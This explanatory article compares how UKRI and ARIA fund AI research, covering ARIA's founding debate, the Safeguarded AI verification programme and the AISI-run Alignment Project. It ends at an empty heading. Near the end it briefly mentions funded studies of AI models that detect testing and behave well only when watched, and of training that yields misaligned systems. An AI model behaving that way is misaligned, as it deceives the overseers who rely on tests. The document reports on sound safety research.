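# UK Research and Innovation and ARIA: how two public funders divide AI research

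## Why ARIA was set up outside UKRI, 2020 to 2023

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) are public bodies that fund research in the United Kingdom, including research on artificial intelligence (AI). UKRI is the country's main public research funder, with a budget of about £8 billion in 2021. ARIA is far smaller. Parliament created it in 2022 to fund research that will probably fail but would matter a great deal if it worked, and it was formally established in January 2023. Both now fund work on making AI systems safe, but under different rules, because Parliament placed ARIA outside UKRI and freed it from several of the controls that apply to UKRI.

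### Two ways of funding research

UKRI was new when the argument over ARIA began. It opened in 2018 under the Higher Education and Research Act 2017, which combined nine organisations: seven research councils, each covering a group of disciplines; Research England, which gives English universities block grants; and Innovate UK, which funds research and development in businesses. By 2021 it was supporting 54,006 people at 3,942 universities, firms and other organisations, according to the UK government's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2021), the policy statement explaining ministers' plans for the new agency.

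Most of UKRI's research money moves by open call. Ottoline Leyser, the plant biologist who became UKRI's chief executive in 2020, described the process to MPs in Hansard's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill (First sitting)* (2021). A research council invites applications, researchers propose their own projects, other specialists peer review them, and the council picks the set of projects it thinks will best serve the country. Grants last three years on average, according to Leyser in the Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020). Anyone may apply, but Leyser conceded that in practice the system suits established universities, institutes and firms that know how to apply, and that a gifted programmer working from home struggles to get in.

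ARIA was modelled on an American agency, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the United States founded in 1958 after the Soviet launch of Sputnik and later renamed DARPA, adding "Defense". DARPA hires scientists and engineers for a few years at a time as programme managers. Each of them designs a programme around a technical goal, chooses teams in universities and companies to pursue it, and stops paying for work that leads nowhere. This system produced ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew. Regina Dugan, a former director of DARPA, told the MPs examining the ARIA Bill that the agency's managers identify the proposals that could help reach the goal, including risky ones, and build a programme from them. Dugan said they do not rank proposals by a consensus of peer reviewers, because ranking tends to favour the most conservative ones. Peter Highnam, then DARPA's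 deputy director, said the agency had stayed nimble because it had temporary staff, projects that end, and no fixed assets. Highnam accepted that an agency without these features might suit Britain better, but said it would be a different kind of agency from DARPA.

Dominic Cummings, chief adviser to the prime minister, Boris Johnson, was the proposal's best-known champion. In the Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2021), he recalled agreeing to join Downing Street in July 2019 on four conditions, including a doubled science budget and "some ARPA-like entity". The Queen's Speech that October included the agency, and the March 2020 Budget committed £800 million to it. The money was to cover five years, and the November 2020 spending review awarded £50 million of it, according to Research Professional News' *Government told to clearly identify the need*. The £800 million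 averages £160 million a year, or about 2% of UKRI's spending at the time.

### The government's reasons

Ministers decided in February 2021 that ARIA would be independent of UKRI, as Times Higher Education's *Meet Aria* (2021) reported that month. In its policy statement a month later, the government conceded that ARIA would go without UKRI's expertise, the economies of scale of a large organisation, and a ready means of coordinating its spending with other programmes. But ARIA was supposed to fund science in ways that UKRI's governance did not permit. It needed light project approvals to move fast and at a distance from central government, and those required financial arrangements of its own. The government also wanted a small, flat organisation with a distinct culture, which is hard to create inside a large one.

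The UK government illustrated how ARIA would work with an invented case. An industrial engineer comes to ARIA with an idea for a flying personal transport device. Within weeks ARIA pays her £50,000 to spend three months on a fuller proposal. The proposal succeeds, so ARIA hires her and gives her £20 million to spend over five years. After that, each decision needs approval from both the director of her technical office and the chief executive. She commissions materials research from Glasgow, Oxford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sets groups of academics and companies to work on fuel, and hires consultants to study the transport market of 2050. She starts and stops projects at will as evidence comes in. At the end, ARIA's staff help her pass the intellectual property to companies, invest alongside them or spin out new ones.

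For a research council grant, an outside applicant proposes the idea, a panel of peers judges it, and the funder then checks that the money is spent as proposed. UKRI does run programmes with set goals, but Leyser told MPs that these too tend to work through open calls. In the government's example of an ARIA programme, the idea comes from an employee, who can drop a project halfway through and move the money. The government left ARIA's leaders to decide whether to use peer review at all. At £20 million each, £800 million would pay for at most forty such programmes, so much would depend on the choice of about forty people.

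None of that strictly requires a separate organisation. A spending rule that Leyser explained to the Science and Technology Committee in November 2020 comes closest to requiring one. As UKRI's accounting officer, the official who answers for its money, she had to ask whether each new programme was "novel and contentious" before starting it. If it was, she needed many extra sign-offs from government. Leyser thought some scrutiny of that kind was quite right. But an agency set up to do novel and contentious things would trigger the rule with almost all its work. She also said that money for experiments is difficult to protect when times get harder.

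In March 2021, Cummings told the Science and Technology Committee that almost all science funders use the same measures, chiefly published papers, and the same peer review committees, and so they back the same cautious ideas. He said he had needed 18 months to get rid of a form that asked pure mathematicians to predict the impact of their work. He also argued that Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had to go to California for money because British funders did not think naturally about paying a team to build something. Cummings thought ARIA was worth having only if it avoided these habits. If Parliament meant to put it inside UKRI, he advised, it would do better to give UKRI the money and drop the agency.

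Cummings also told the MPs twice that Leyser agreed with him about keeping ARIA out of UKRI. She had been more guarded four months earlier, when she told the same committee that the agency could operate "entirely effectively" inside UKRI if its budget and freedoms were safe there, and just as well outside. She left the choice to Parliament, though she may have said something firmer to Cummings in private. John Kingman, UKRI's chair, was "very sympathetic" to the argument for more freedom outside, but he wanted the government to reconsider the controls on UKRI at the same time.

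### The case for keeping it inside, or for changing UKRI

Kingman's remark points to the best argument against a separate agency. If the controls were the problem, the government could loosen them for UKRI and improve how it spent nearly all of the science budget, whereas ARIA would affect only a tiny part. Carol Monaghan, an MP on the committee, put this to Cummings and called the new agency "tinkering". Her colleague Dawn Butler asked why UKRI could not have its own high-risk division. Mark Walport, Leyser's predecessor, and Jo Johnson, a former science minister, had both suggested to the committee that there were very few reasons why it could not. In a UK Parliament transcript from October 2020, the physicist Richard Jones saw the attraction of keeping the agency connected to the research councils and Innovate UK, but wondered whether UKRI was mature enough to take risks yet.

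Cummings answered that the government could do both, and that he had spent more of 2020 trying to fix the general system than creating the agency. Kwasi Kwarteng, the business secretary, gave the Science and Technology Committee a different answer the same morning. He thought UKRI did its job well and was not mired in red tape. ARIA would do a different job, with more appetite for risk, and he argued that a healthy research system needs several kinds of funder. His department was also about to start a review of bureaucracy across the whole system. Kwarteng's position is more defensible than Cummings's, but once a minister says that UKRI works, the case for ARIA no longer rests on a failure that needs fixing and becomes a bet that a variety of funders is better. Leyser took the same view in April, when she told the bill committee that ARIA was about adding something new and not about "fixing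 a problem".

UKRI's financial problems made the decision to fund ARIA look worse. In March 2021, UKRI still did not know its budget for the financial year starting in two weeks. Cuts to overseas aid had left it £120 million short of its commitments, and it had warned that it would have to end some grants early. Kingman had said in November that creating the agency at the expense of existing research would be "a very different proposition". Cummings insisted that the £800 million was always meant to be new money. Kwarteng could tell the committee only that he was still negotiating with the Treasury.

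Another concern was duplication. Leyser replied that ARIA should by definition do what nobody else was doing, above all try unusual ways of funding research. She said the concern assumed an agency serving a particular industry. Amanda Solloway, the science minister, told MPs that her department and UKRI were working together to make sure ARIA filled a gap. Both replies described intentions. When Butler asked what the close relationship between ARIA and UKRI should look like in law, Leyser said that one does not necessarily legislate for such things. She put more weight on open communication and good personal relations, though she thought seats or observers on each other's boards were worth considering. Butler did not think they could count on a close relationship developing naturally.

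### An agency without a stated purpose

The Science and Technology Committee published its report on the proposed agency on 12 February 2021. The MPs thought that the agency might work best outside UKRI, according to Times Higher Education's *Ministers must set out remit of ‘high risk’ research funder* (2021). But they said the government had not clearly explained the need for the agency or its remit, and called it "a brand in search of a product". They wanted it to serve a clear client, most likely a government department, and to have only one or two central missions, as Dunton (2021) reported in *Cummings's UK ARPA vision is ‘brand in search of a product’*. They also said ministers should be ready to wait 10 to 15 years for results, according to Computer Weekly, and urged a review of how UKRI could operate with less red tape, according to Research Professional News' *Science and Technology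 Committee urges review of how UKRI can operate*.

The government agreed to make the agency separate from UKRI but rejected the idea of giving it a client. Its purpose was therefore still unsettled when the bill committee met on 14 April 2021, where three academics, none of whom opposed the agency, disagreed at length about what that purpose should be.

James Wilsdon, who studies research policy at the University of Sheffield, said he fully supported creating a new body but worried about the government's approach. He argued that without a defined role, ARIA would have to negotiate its remit with the existing funders, which would itself create bureaucracy. Leaving the first chief executive and chair to define the role would not solve the problem, he argued, because it is hard to choose the right leaders for an organisation before deciding what it is for, and whoever was appointed could use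 it to pursue their own interests. Wilsdon endorsed a proposed clause requiring ARIA to complement UKRI's work, which he hoped would reduce "boundary skirmishes".

Mariana Mazzucato, an economist of innovation at University College London, thought the agency was a good idea if the government structured it well. DARPA had a defence department as a customer, with problems to solve and money to buy the solutions, and she asked which department would do the same for the British agency. In the October 2020 hearing she had raised the possibility of placing the agency in the Cabinet Office, or of creating several agencies in separate departments. She wanted ARIA closer to the centre of government than ministers did, and was not arguing for placing it in UKRI.

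Philip Bond, professor of creativity and innovation at the University of Manchester, disagreed and called the lack of clarity "extraordinarily good". He said the original ARPA had started with little more than an instruction to develop strategic advantage, and that an able director could find customers. He also noted that about £200 million a year was too little to fund a moonshot. He replied to the charge of capture by saying that trusting people means letting them make choices, which is different from capture.

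The American witnesses gave Bond only partial support. Pierre Azoulay, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told MPs that he had searched the Bill for a high-level mission like those of DARPA and its energy counterpart, and had not found one. But he supported having two funders, which he described as complements, not substitutes.

Kwarteng had already replied for the government that ARIA's leaders would choose its missions. A forthcoming innovation strategy would set out what he called "tramlines", which the head of ARIA could adopt, adapt or reject. Each programme would have a defined goal, even though the agency had none. This does not answer Wilsdon's complaint that everything was left to the appointments. But it meant that ARIA could later decide to spend £59 million on Safeguarded AI, its programme of mathematical tools for checking AI systems, without a minister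 having to choose the subject.

### Freedom of information

The government's plan to exempt ARIA from freedom of information requests drew some of the sharpest criticism and was the weakest part of its case. Ministers argued that a small body with few administrators should not have the burden of answering requests, and promised that ARIA would publish information about its work without being asked. Leyser told the bill committee that UKRI, with its £8 billion budget, received about 30 requests a month and had a team to deal with them, which she was happy to do. Wilsdon knew of no evidence that freedom of information laws hold back innovation, and noted that DARPA is subject to them. Highnam, asked about oversight in general, described rigorous technical and financial reviews and rules on conflicts of interest, and said that DARPA "could not operate any other way".

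Bond offered a better argument than the government's. He said that people attempting something that looks impossible grow more cautious under close scrutiny, so some opacity helps. This is psychologically plausible, but he also pointed to the secrecy around some American agencies, which are secretive partly because they work on defence. ARIA was not meant to focus on defence.

### What the 2022 Act settled

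The Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act became law in February 2022 with the government's design largely intact. The Act allows ARIA to give particular weight to research that could bring large benefits but carries a high risk of failure, so a run of failed projects does not by itself show that ARIA has strayed from its remit. ARIA is exempt from freedom of information law and public procurement rules. The government justified the procurement exemption by the need to buy things such as new scientific equipment quickly.

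Ministers kept a power to give ARIA directions in the interests of national security because, according to their policy statement, hostile parties might want the technologies it produced. They have no general power to direct ARIA, and the UK government's *Agreement on the Independence of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* contrasts this with the general power they have over UKRI. Some thought that ministers had kept too much power. Graham Stringer, an MP on the Science and Technology Committee, read the Bill's governance provisions as letting them take control at any time, and Cummings agreed that the Bill contained too many restrictions. Kwarteng defended the arrangement by saying that he would have to answer to Parliament for the agency and needed some means of doing so. ARIA's accountability to Parliament is also supported by the National Audit Office, which audits public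 bodies on Parliament's behalf and examines ARIA's accounts every year. The minister lays those accounts and an annual report before Parliament.

The Act also protects ARIA from an impatient government. A minister can dissolve it by regulations, but not until ten years after the Act became law, in 2032. Ten years is the low end of the committee's estimate of how long results would take. Azoulay guessed that it would take at least 15 years to know whether ARIA had fulfilled its mission, and said even that might be optimistic. The protection could well end before anyone can judge ARIA's results. It also doesn't extend to ARIA's income, which comes as grants from its sponsor department, the ministry responsible for it.

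Nothing in the Act obliges ARIA and UKRI to work together. Butler had noticed this gap in the Bill, and Kwarteng had told her that it would make no sense to mention UKRI in legislation for a stand-alone body. The Act does not contain the clause that Wilsdon wanted. The closest substitute is the agreement on ARIA's independence, in which the UK government and the three devolved administrations call it essential that ARIA complement existing funders and not duplicate them. But they describe the agreement as a statement of political intent that no court can enforce, and UKRI is not a party to it. ARIA's framework document, which sets out further terms of its governance, is an agreement with the sponsor department. The government's Chief Scientific Adviser sits on ARIA's board and meets counterparts from the devolved administrations twice a year to pass their governments' priorities on to ARIA,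 which need not respond. Coordination with UKRI therefore depends on the people in charge, much as Leyser had recommended.

ARIA was created by a commencement order, the legal step that brings an Act into force. Its founding chief executive was Ilan Gur, a materials scientist who had founded the organisation Activate, and its chair was Matt Clifford, who ran the investment firm Entrepreneur First. Physics World's *UK creates ‘high-risk, high reward’ research funding agency* lists the rest of the first board, including the Nobel-winning chemist David MacMillan and Kate Bingham, who had chaired the government's Vaccines Taskforce. The board next had to find ARIA's programme directors, called programme managers in the 2021 papers, on whom every witness had said the agency would depend.

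## Safeguarded AI and UKRI's AI programmes, 2023 to 2026

David Dalrymple, a software engineer, was one of ARIA's first programme directors. He had spent years working on the idea that mathematics could guarantee the safety of AI systems, and ARIA based its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme on that idea. UKRI plans to spend about £1.6 billion on AI between 2026 and 2030. Most of that money is for developing and using AI, and UKRI's AI strategy gives no figure for safety.

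### Budgets after the 2025 spending review

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then sponsored both bodies, published their budgets in October 2025, after the government's spending review. DSIT (2025) planned £38.6 billion for UKRI and £1.22 billion for ARIA over the four financial years from April 2026, and promised to look for chances to give ARIA more. ARIA's budget is 2.4% of UKRI's in the first of those years and 4% in the last.

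| £ million | 2026–27 | 2027–28 | 2028–29 | 2029–30 | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKRI, total | 9,220 | 9,589 | 9,791 | 9,986 | 38,586 |
| UKRI, AI | 244 | 363 | 455 | 524 | 1,584 |
| ARIA, total | 220 | 300 | 300 | 400 | 1,220 |

The AI figures come from UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*. The yearly amounts add up to slightly more than the total because of rounding. The figures combine £1,133 million for research on government priorities with £452 million to help companies grow. Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025) put AI spending at almost £400 million a year by 2030, a figure that excludes the money for companies.

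UKRI's £1.6 billion is larger than ARIA's whole budget, and UKRI will spend more than that on AI. The figure excludes AI research within UKRI's other programmes and £750 million for a national supercomputing service in Edinburgh. It could also change, because it includes work that UKRI does for DSIT and DSIT has not settled all the plans, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*.

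ARIA has no budget line for AI, but its *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026) breaks down research spending by "opportunity space", its name for a field in which its directors build programmes. In 2025–26 ARIA spent £14.6 million on Mathematics for Safe AI, which then contained Safeguarded AI, up from £2.3 million the year before. It also spent £23.1 million on more efficient computing hardware, mainly for AI, £1.5 million on AI systems that plan and run scientific experiments, and £0.3 million on Trust Everything, Everywhere, a new field concerned with secure dealings among people, devices and AI agents. These four fields total £39.5 million, or 31% of ARIA's research spending that year, while UKRI's AI line is 4% of its budget. The comparison is rough because UKRI's line omits so much, but AI takes up a far larger share of ARIA's portfolio.

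### The original design of Safeguarded AI

Developers usually judge an AI system's safety by testing it, but no set of tests covers every situation the system could meet. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis of early 2024, Dalrymple proposed making AI systems safe by design instead. His programme would use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper" to keep other AI systems within agreed limits in a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid. ARIA wanted the resulting safety guarantees to be quantitative, like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

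Dalrymple and colleagues described the general approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The approach has three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. For the grid, engineers would first write the world model, a mathematical description of how demand, power stations and cables behave, including what is uncertain about them. They would then write the specification, for instance that the chance of a blackout in any year must stay below a stated limit. An AI system would produce a controller for the grid and a proof certificate, which is a mathematical argument that the controller meets the specification in the modelled grid. The verifier, a small and well-understood program, would check the certificate.

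This arrangement is useful because checking a certificate can be much easier than finding one. Suppose a function V assigns a number to every state of the grid. V is never negative, it is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and its expected value never rises from one moment to the next. Then the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from a starting state x is at most V(x). If V(x) is 0.001, the risk is at most one in a thousand. Mathematicians call such a function a supermartingale, and a team led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham studies certificates of this kind for ARIA. A neural network can search for V by any method, and nobody needs to trust the network because the verifier only has to check that V has these properties.

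However, the guarantee is only as good as the world model. If the engineers forget one way a grid can fail, the proof will still be valid and the grid may still fail. Nora Ammann, who helped run the programme from the start and now directs it, accepts that trust depends on the specifications and assumptions. In the programme's second thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, she wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions. She also proposes comparing incoming measurements with the model while a system is running, and having a backup controller. These precautions reduce the problem, but people still have to decide what goes into the model.

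ARIA divided the work into three technical areas (TAs). TA1 was to supply the tools: a mathematical language for models and specifications (TA1.1), software to store them and check proofs (TA1.2), and user interfaces (TA1.3). TA1.4 covered the social and legal questions that the technology raises. TA2 was to develop the machine learning needed to build models and train AI systems that came with proofs. TA3 was to try the method in industries such as energy, telecommunications and clinical trials. In one TA3 project, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work.

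TA2's funding was unusually concentrated. ARIA (2025) planned to award £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget, to one non-profit organisation. It first offered to fund up to five teams for three and a half months while they wrote full proposals. The winner would work from the beginning of 2026 until the programme ended in late 2027, and would need strict security and governance that kept its decisions in the public interest. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was to support the effort as Scientific Director.

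### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA never awarded the £18 million. Dalrymple explained why in an interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, November 2025). Over the previous year, every leading AI model had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities TA2 was supposed to develop, and that he would probably not choose any of the applicants. He mentioned this to Ammann and to Ant Rowstron, ARIA's chief technology officer, shortly before applications closed. Rowstron asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and Ilan Gur, then chief executive, approved the decision.

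This is close to how ministers had pictured ARIA working in 2021. The reasoning was sound, because AI companies were already spending heavily on general capabilities and £18 million of public money would have added little. Ammann later cited a test in which an AI model rebuilt a 16,000-line piece of biology software on its own. The testers estimated that the work would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks.

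But TA2 was also supposed to give these capabilities to an organisation with strong public-interest governance, and the new plan has no equivalent. It relies on whatever models the AI companies produce. The programme does not have to trust those models blindly, because the verifier checks their proofs, but Ammann concedes that the models' usefulness will still depend on how aligned and reliable they are. One of her open questions is whether leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". The programme therefore depends on progress in alignment research, which ARIA and UKRI both support through the Alignment Project.

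In early 2026 ARIA also dropped the second phase of TA3, though it let existing projects finish. ARIA explains on the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, that TA3 was meant to demonstrate a much safer way of offering powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. This assumed that developers might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available, and ARIA concluded that events had proved this false. Ammann adds that an international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would work on making society more resilient. This is a retreat from the 2024 plan, which was supposed to persuade the world to release powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper. The new plan is to use AI to strengthen the systems that other people's AI might attack, which is a more realistic goal for a programme that ends in 2027.

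Dalrymple then became the programme's technical adviser and Ammann took over as director. In her thesis of May 2026, she moved the £18 million to TA1, which now covers software, hardware and scientific models as well as physical systems such as grids. Ammann compares TA1's most ambitious goal to the relational model of 1970, the basis of most modern databases. She wants a single mathematical foundation that lets engineers combine very different kinds of models, and a database that large numbers of AI agents can use in parallel. The database could require a proof for each new entry, so that every theorem in it would be correct as long as the proof checker and its axioms were.

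The applications, which ARIA has renumbered as TA2, begin with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea was a firewall with a mathematical proof of correctness, to protect the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use. A good precedent is HACMS, a DARPA programme of the 2010s led by Kathleen Fisher, who became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026. Its verified software withstood sustained attacks by hired testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard, but the effort of writing proofs grew too fast as systems got bigger. Ammann is betting that AI can now do most of the proof-writing.

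ARIA has moved Safeguarded AI into its Trust Everything, Everywhere field, which also includes a newer programme called Scaling Trust. Scaling Trust aims to let AI agents negotiate and cooperate securely on people's behalf. Alex Obadia directs it, with a budget of nearly £50 million. Most of its first teams are building tools, such as software that audits the protocols agents use to communicate. ARIA's *Funded projects* also describes research on "self-proving" models, which learn to give a checkable proof with each answer. These proofs are very similar to the certificates in Safeguarded AI, so the most likely place for ARIA's work on proofs to be duplicated may be within ARIA. Having both programmes in one field should make any duplication easier to notice.

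### UKRI's AI programmes

UKRI published its first AI strategy in February 2026. Charlotte Deane, who heads UKRI's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, is responsible for the AI programme. The strategy has six priorities: new AI technology, AI as a tool for research, skills, adoption by businesses and public services, responsible and trustworthy AI, and data and computing. Under trustworthy AI, UKRI promises research on assurance, safety, explainability and bias, and Deane names alignment among the issues it must take into account. UKRI did not divide the £1.6 billion between the six priorities.

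The commitments for which UKRI gave a figure are mostly about capability. When it launched the strategy, it highlighted three that the government had already announced: up to £250 million for cloud computing, up to £137 million for AI in science (starting with drug discovery), and £36 million for a supercomputer at Cambridge.

In June 2026 UKRI announced two AI research laboratories, led by Oxford and University College London (UCL). Saran (2026) reported in *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* that the two would receive £60 million in total. The money is meant to attract researchers and create doctoral places, according to *£60m investment backs next generation of UK AI research*, a notice from the university consortium SES. UKRI also pays for AI research hubs and doctoral training centres elsewhere.

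That November it named 20 Turing AI Fellows, at a cost of more than £39 million. Three are AI researchers UKRI is helping to bring to the UK, and 17 are specialists in other subjects who will use AI in their work, one of them to read more than a million handwritten wills. Of the projects UKRI described, the closest to AI safety is Oxford physicist Jocelyn Monroe's, which will use the search for dark matter to develop more trustworthy AI for detecting extremely rare events. The announcement also mentions "nuclear safety", which refers to monitoring reactors.

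UKRI has programmes devoted to the risks of AI. It supports Responsible AI UK, a national research network that followed a programme on trustworthy autonomous systems such as robots. UK RAi (2025) reported joint projects in India, partnerships in the United States and membership of a European body on trustworthy AI. The Arts and Humanities Research Council, part of UKRI, places fellows in government departments and regulators to work on AI regulation, safety and public trust.

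It is therefore impossible to say what share of UKRI's AI money goes to safety. ARIA's Safeguarded AI and Scaling Trust programmes together cost just under £109 million, which UKRI would match by spending 7% of its AI budget line on safety. UKRI may well spend that much if safety includes bias, explainability and the testing of medical AI. ARIA could easily be the larger funder of work on mathematical guarantees.

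### Where the two funders overlap

The subjects overlap most in what UKRI calls assurance, or evidence that an AI system is fit for use. UKRI wants assured AI in regulated industries by 2031, and this evidence can include tests, audits and documentation as well as proofs. ARIA pays specifically for proofs that a computer can check. The redirection has still brought ARIA closer to UKRI's territory. UKRI plans to spend £718 million on a group of technologies that includes cybersecurity, and in its AI strategy it promises to work with national security agencies on assured AI for cyber defence. In 2024 a power-grid controller with a mathematical guarantee was clearly an ARIA project. Either funder could now support secure software, and the only difference is that ARIA would require a proof.

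ARIA funds six teams on the social side of Safeguarded AI, under TA1.4. Markus Brill at the University of Warwick studies how to combine different people's preferences about safety, and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI works on AI systems that follow the law. Researchers at Birmingham and a German institute are studying how to verify an AI system's safety while preserving privacy. Responsible AI UK could plausibly fund any of these projects, but ARIA wants results that apply directly to building and deploying safeguarded AI. For example, a specification has to include an acceptable level of risk, and somebody has to set that level in a way the people affected will accept. UKRI's fellows work on broader policy questions.

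ARIA and UKRI fund many of the same institutions. The theory teams in ARIA's *Funded projects* include groups at Oxford, UCL, Edinburgh, York, Bristol and Birmingham, all of which also receive money from UKRI. This is not in itself duplication, which would require both funders to pay for the same work. ARIA's list does not establish that for any team, because it gives each team's leader and institution but not their other grants.

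More likely, ARIA builds on what UKRI has already paid for. UKRI will give English universities £8.9 billion in block grants over the four years, which helps maintain the departments where many of ARIA's researchers work. ARIA can then hire a group of category theorists (mathematicians who study how structures fit together) for a few years without having trained or employed them beforehand. ARIA has also awarded a grant to the Natural Environment Research Council, which is part of UKRI.

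ARIA reaches some people whom UKRI's system tends to miss. Leyser had conceded that outsiders struggle to get UKRI grants. ARIA funds theoretical work by two independent researchers, David Corfield and Matteo Capucci, as well as by small non-profit groups and academics in Pisa and Tallinn. Four of the six TA1.4 teams come from outside universities. Universities received 38% of the money ARIA awarded across all its programmes in 2025–26, whereas they receive a large majority of UKRI's funding.

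UKRI and ARIA now select projects in more similar ways than they did in 2021. UKRI has reserved £3.3 billion, about 9% of its budget, for projects that researchers propose themselves. It now puts one senior person in charge of each of its programmes on government priorities, such as Deane for AI, and says it will move money as opportunities arise. ARIA finds most of its teams through open calls. In its current cybersecurity call, it reviews applications every quarter and may fund none of them.

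The two funders differ more after the award. ARIA's cybersecurity teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team of attackers tests each system they build. ARIA can end any of its research agreements with 60 days' notice, whereas Leyser put the average UKRI grant at three years. This makes it easy for ARIA to drop an outdated plan, but researchers can lose time as a result. The teams that ARIA paid to prepare for TA2 spent three and a half months writing proposals for a grant that it then withdrew.

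## The Alignment Project, a fund that both support

UKRI and ARIA both back the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for research on AI alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend and remain under human oversight. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government's AI safety research organisation, launched the fund in July 2025 and manages it. Thirteen other organisations also back it, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. UKRI had a larger and much better documented role in an earlier grant scheme with AISI.

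### AISI's first grants

AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests AI models. Its first grant scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, opened in October 2024 and funded research on protecting the parts of society where people use AI, such as hospitals, financial markets and schools, from the risks of advanced AI. The scheme started with £4 million, which was due to rise to £8.5 million, and offered up to £200,000 per project, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*.

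UKRI ran the competition through its Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and Innovate UK, which administered the peer review and the awards, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024). They kept the option of drawing up part of the shortlist by lottery. More than 300 teams applied. Over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, which were then assessed by an expert panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security firm NCC Group. AISI chose 20 of these and listed them in *Strengthening AI resilience*. In one, Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham is studying how to investigate accidents involving AI and learn from them. In another, Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang at Oxford are working on how AI should handle choices in which no option is clearly best.

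AISI led its next scheme, the Challenge Fund, itself. The fund opened in March 2025 with £5 million for AI security research, and universities and non-profits abroad could apply. AISI's *Grants* describes how AISI researchers helped shortlisted applicants improve their proposals. The Alignment Project adopted this method, and UKRI no longer had an announced role in running the competition.

### The launch in July 2025

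The fund started with more than £15 million. It offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and sometimes more, along with up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services. Private investors were to put venture capital into companies working on alignment. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the other first backers as UKRI, ARIA, Anthropic, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund.

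AISI's £15 million, worth roughly $20 million, was a lot of money for alignment research. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of such work, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

AISI asked for research on how to stop AI systems from endangering people's security even when the systems try to, and on how to design systems that do not try. Seven outside advisers guide the fund, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Shafi Goldwasser and Zico Kolter, and Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Bengio was already Scientific Director of Safeguarded AI at the time. None of the other six works for UKRI or ARIA.

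### The first round

Applications were open for six weeks, until 10 September 2025. AISI received more than 800, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Each began as an expression of interest, with no more than 500 words on the problem and the proposed solution. AISI's researchers, acting as "research sponsors", judged these on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver.

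They shortlisted 101, or about one in eight. A sponsor then spent three or four weeks working with each shortlisted team on its research plan and budget. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. The sponsors could not sit on the final panel because AISI wanted to avoid "advocacy bias", according to its *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

In February 2026, AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced awards to 60 projects in eight countries. It also announced another £12 million, which brought the total to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this. Microsoft, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute and several philanthropic and investment funds joined at the same time. OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant did not influence the selection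 and would pay for more of the proposals that reviewers had already vetted. If so, AISI had more good proposals than it could originally afford.

One of the funded projects is at Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, which is developing a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. This design resembles the split between prover and verifier in Safeguarded AI, but a check in ordinary language cannot give the certainty of a mathematical proof.

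Bengio is also one of the fund's advisers, but AISI did not mention this when it announced LawZero's award. AISI had promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, and according to its description of the selection process, the advisers have no part in choosing winners. However, AISI has not explained how it handled LawZero's application, which makes the concern harder to dismiss.

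The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are studying how rules and information could shape the behaviour of AI systems. One of their topics is memory, because an AI system, unlike a human employee, can be made to forget things. At Stanford, the physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. Today's methods produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach.

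Researchers at the ELLIS Institute in Germany are studying whether AI models can detect that someone is testing them. A model with this ability could behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, which would make the tests much less useful. The grant pays for five people to work full time for two years, according to the ELLIS Institute (2026). Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes another project, in which Ben Van Roy is building a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system.

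### The second round that did not open

When ministers announced the awards in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, they promised a second round in summer 2026. AISI's website still gave that date in March. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and said AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". AISI expected to offer other academic grants, but it gave no reason for the change and no date for another round.

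### What UKRI and ARIA contributed

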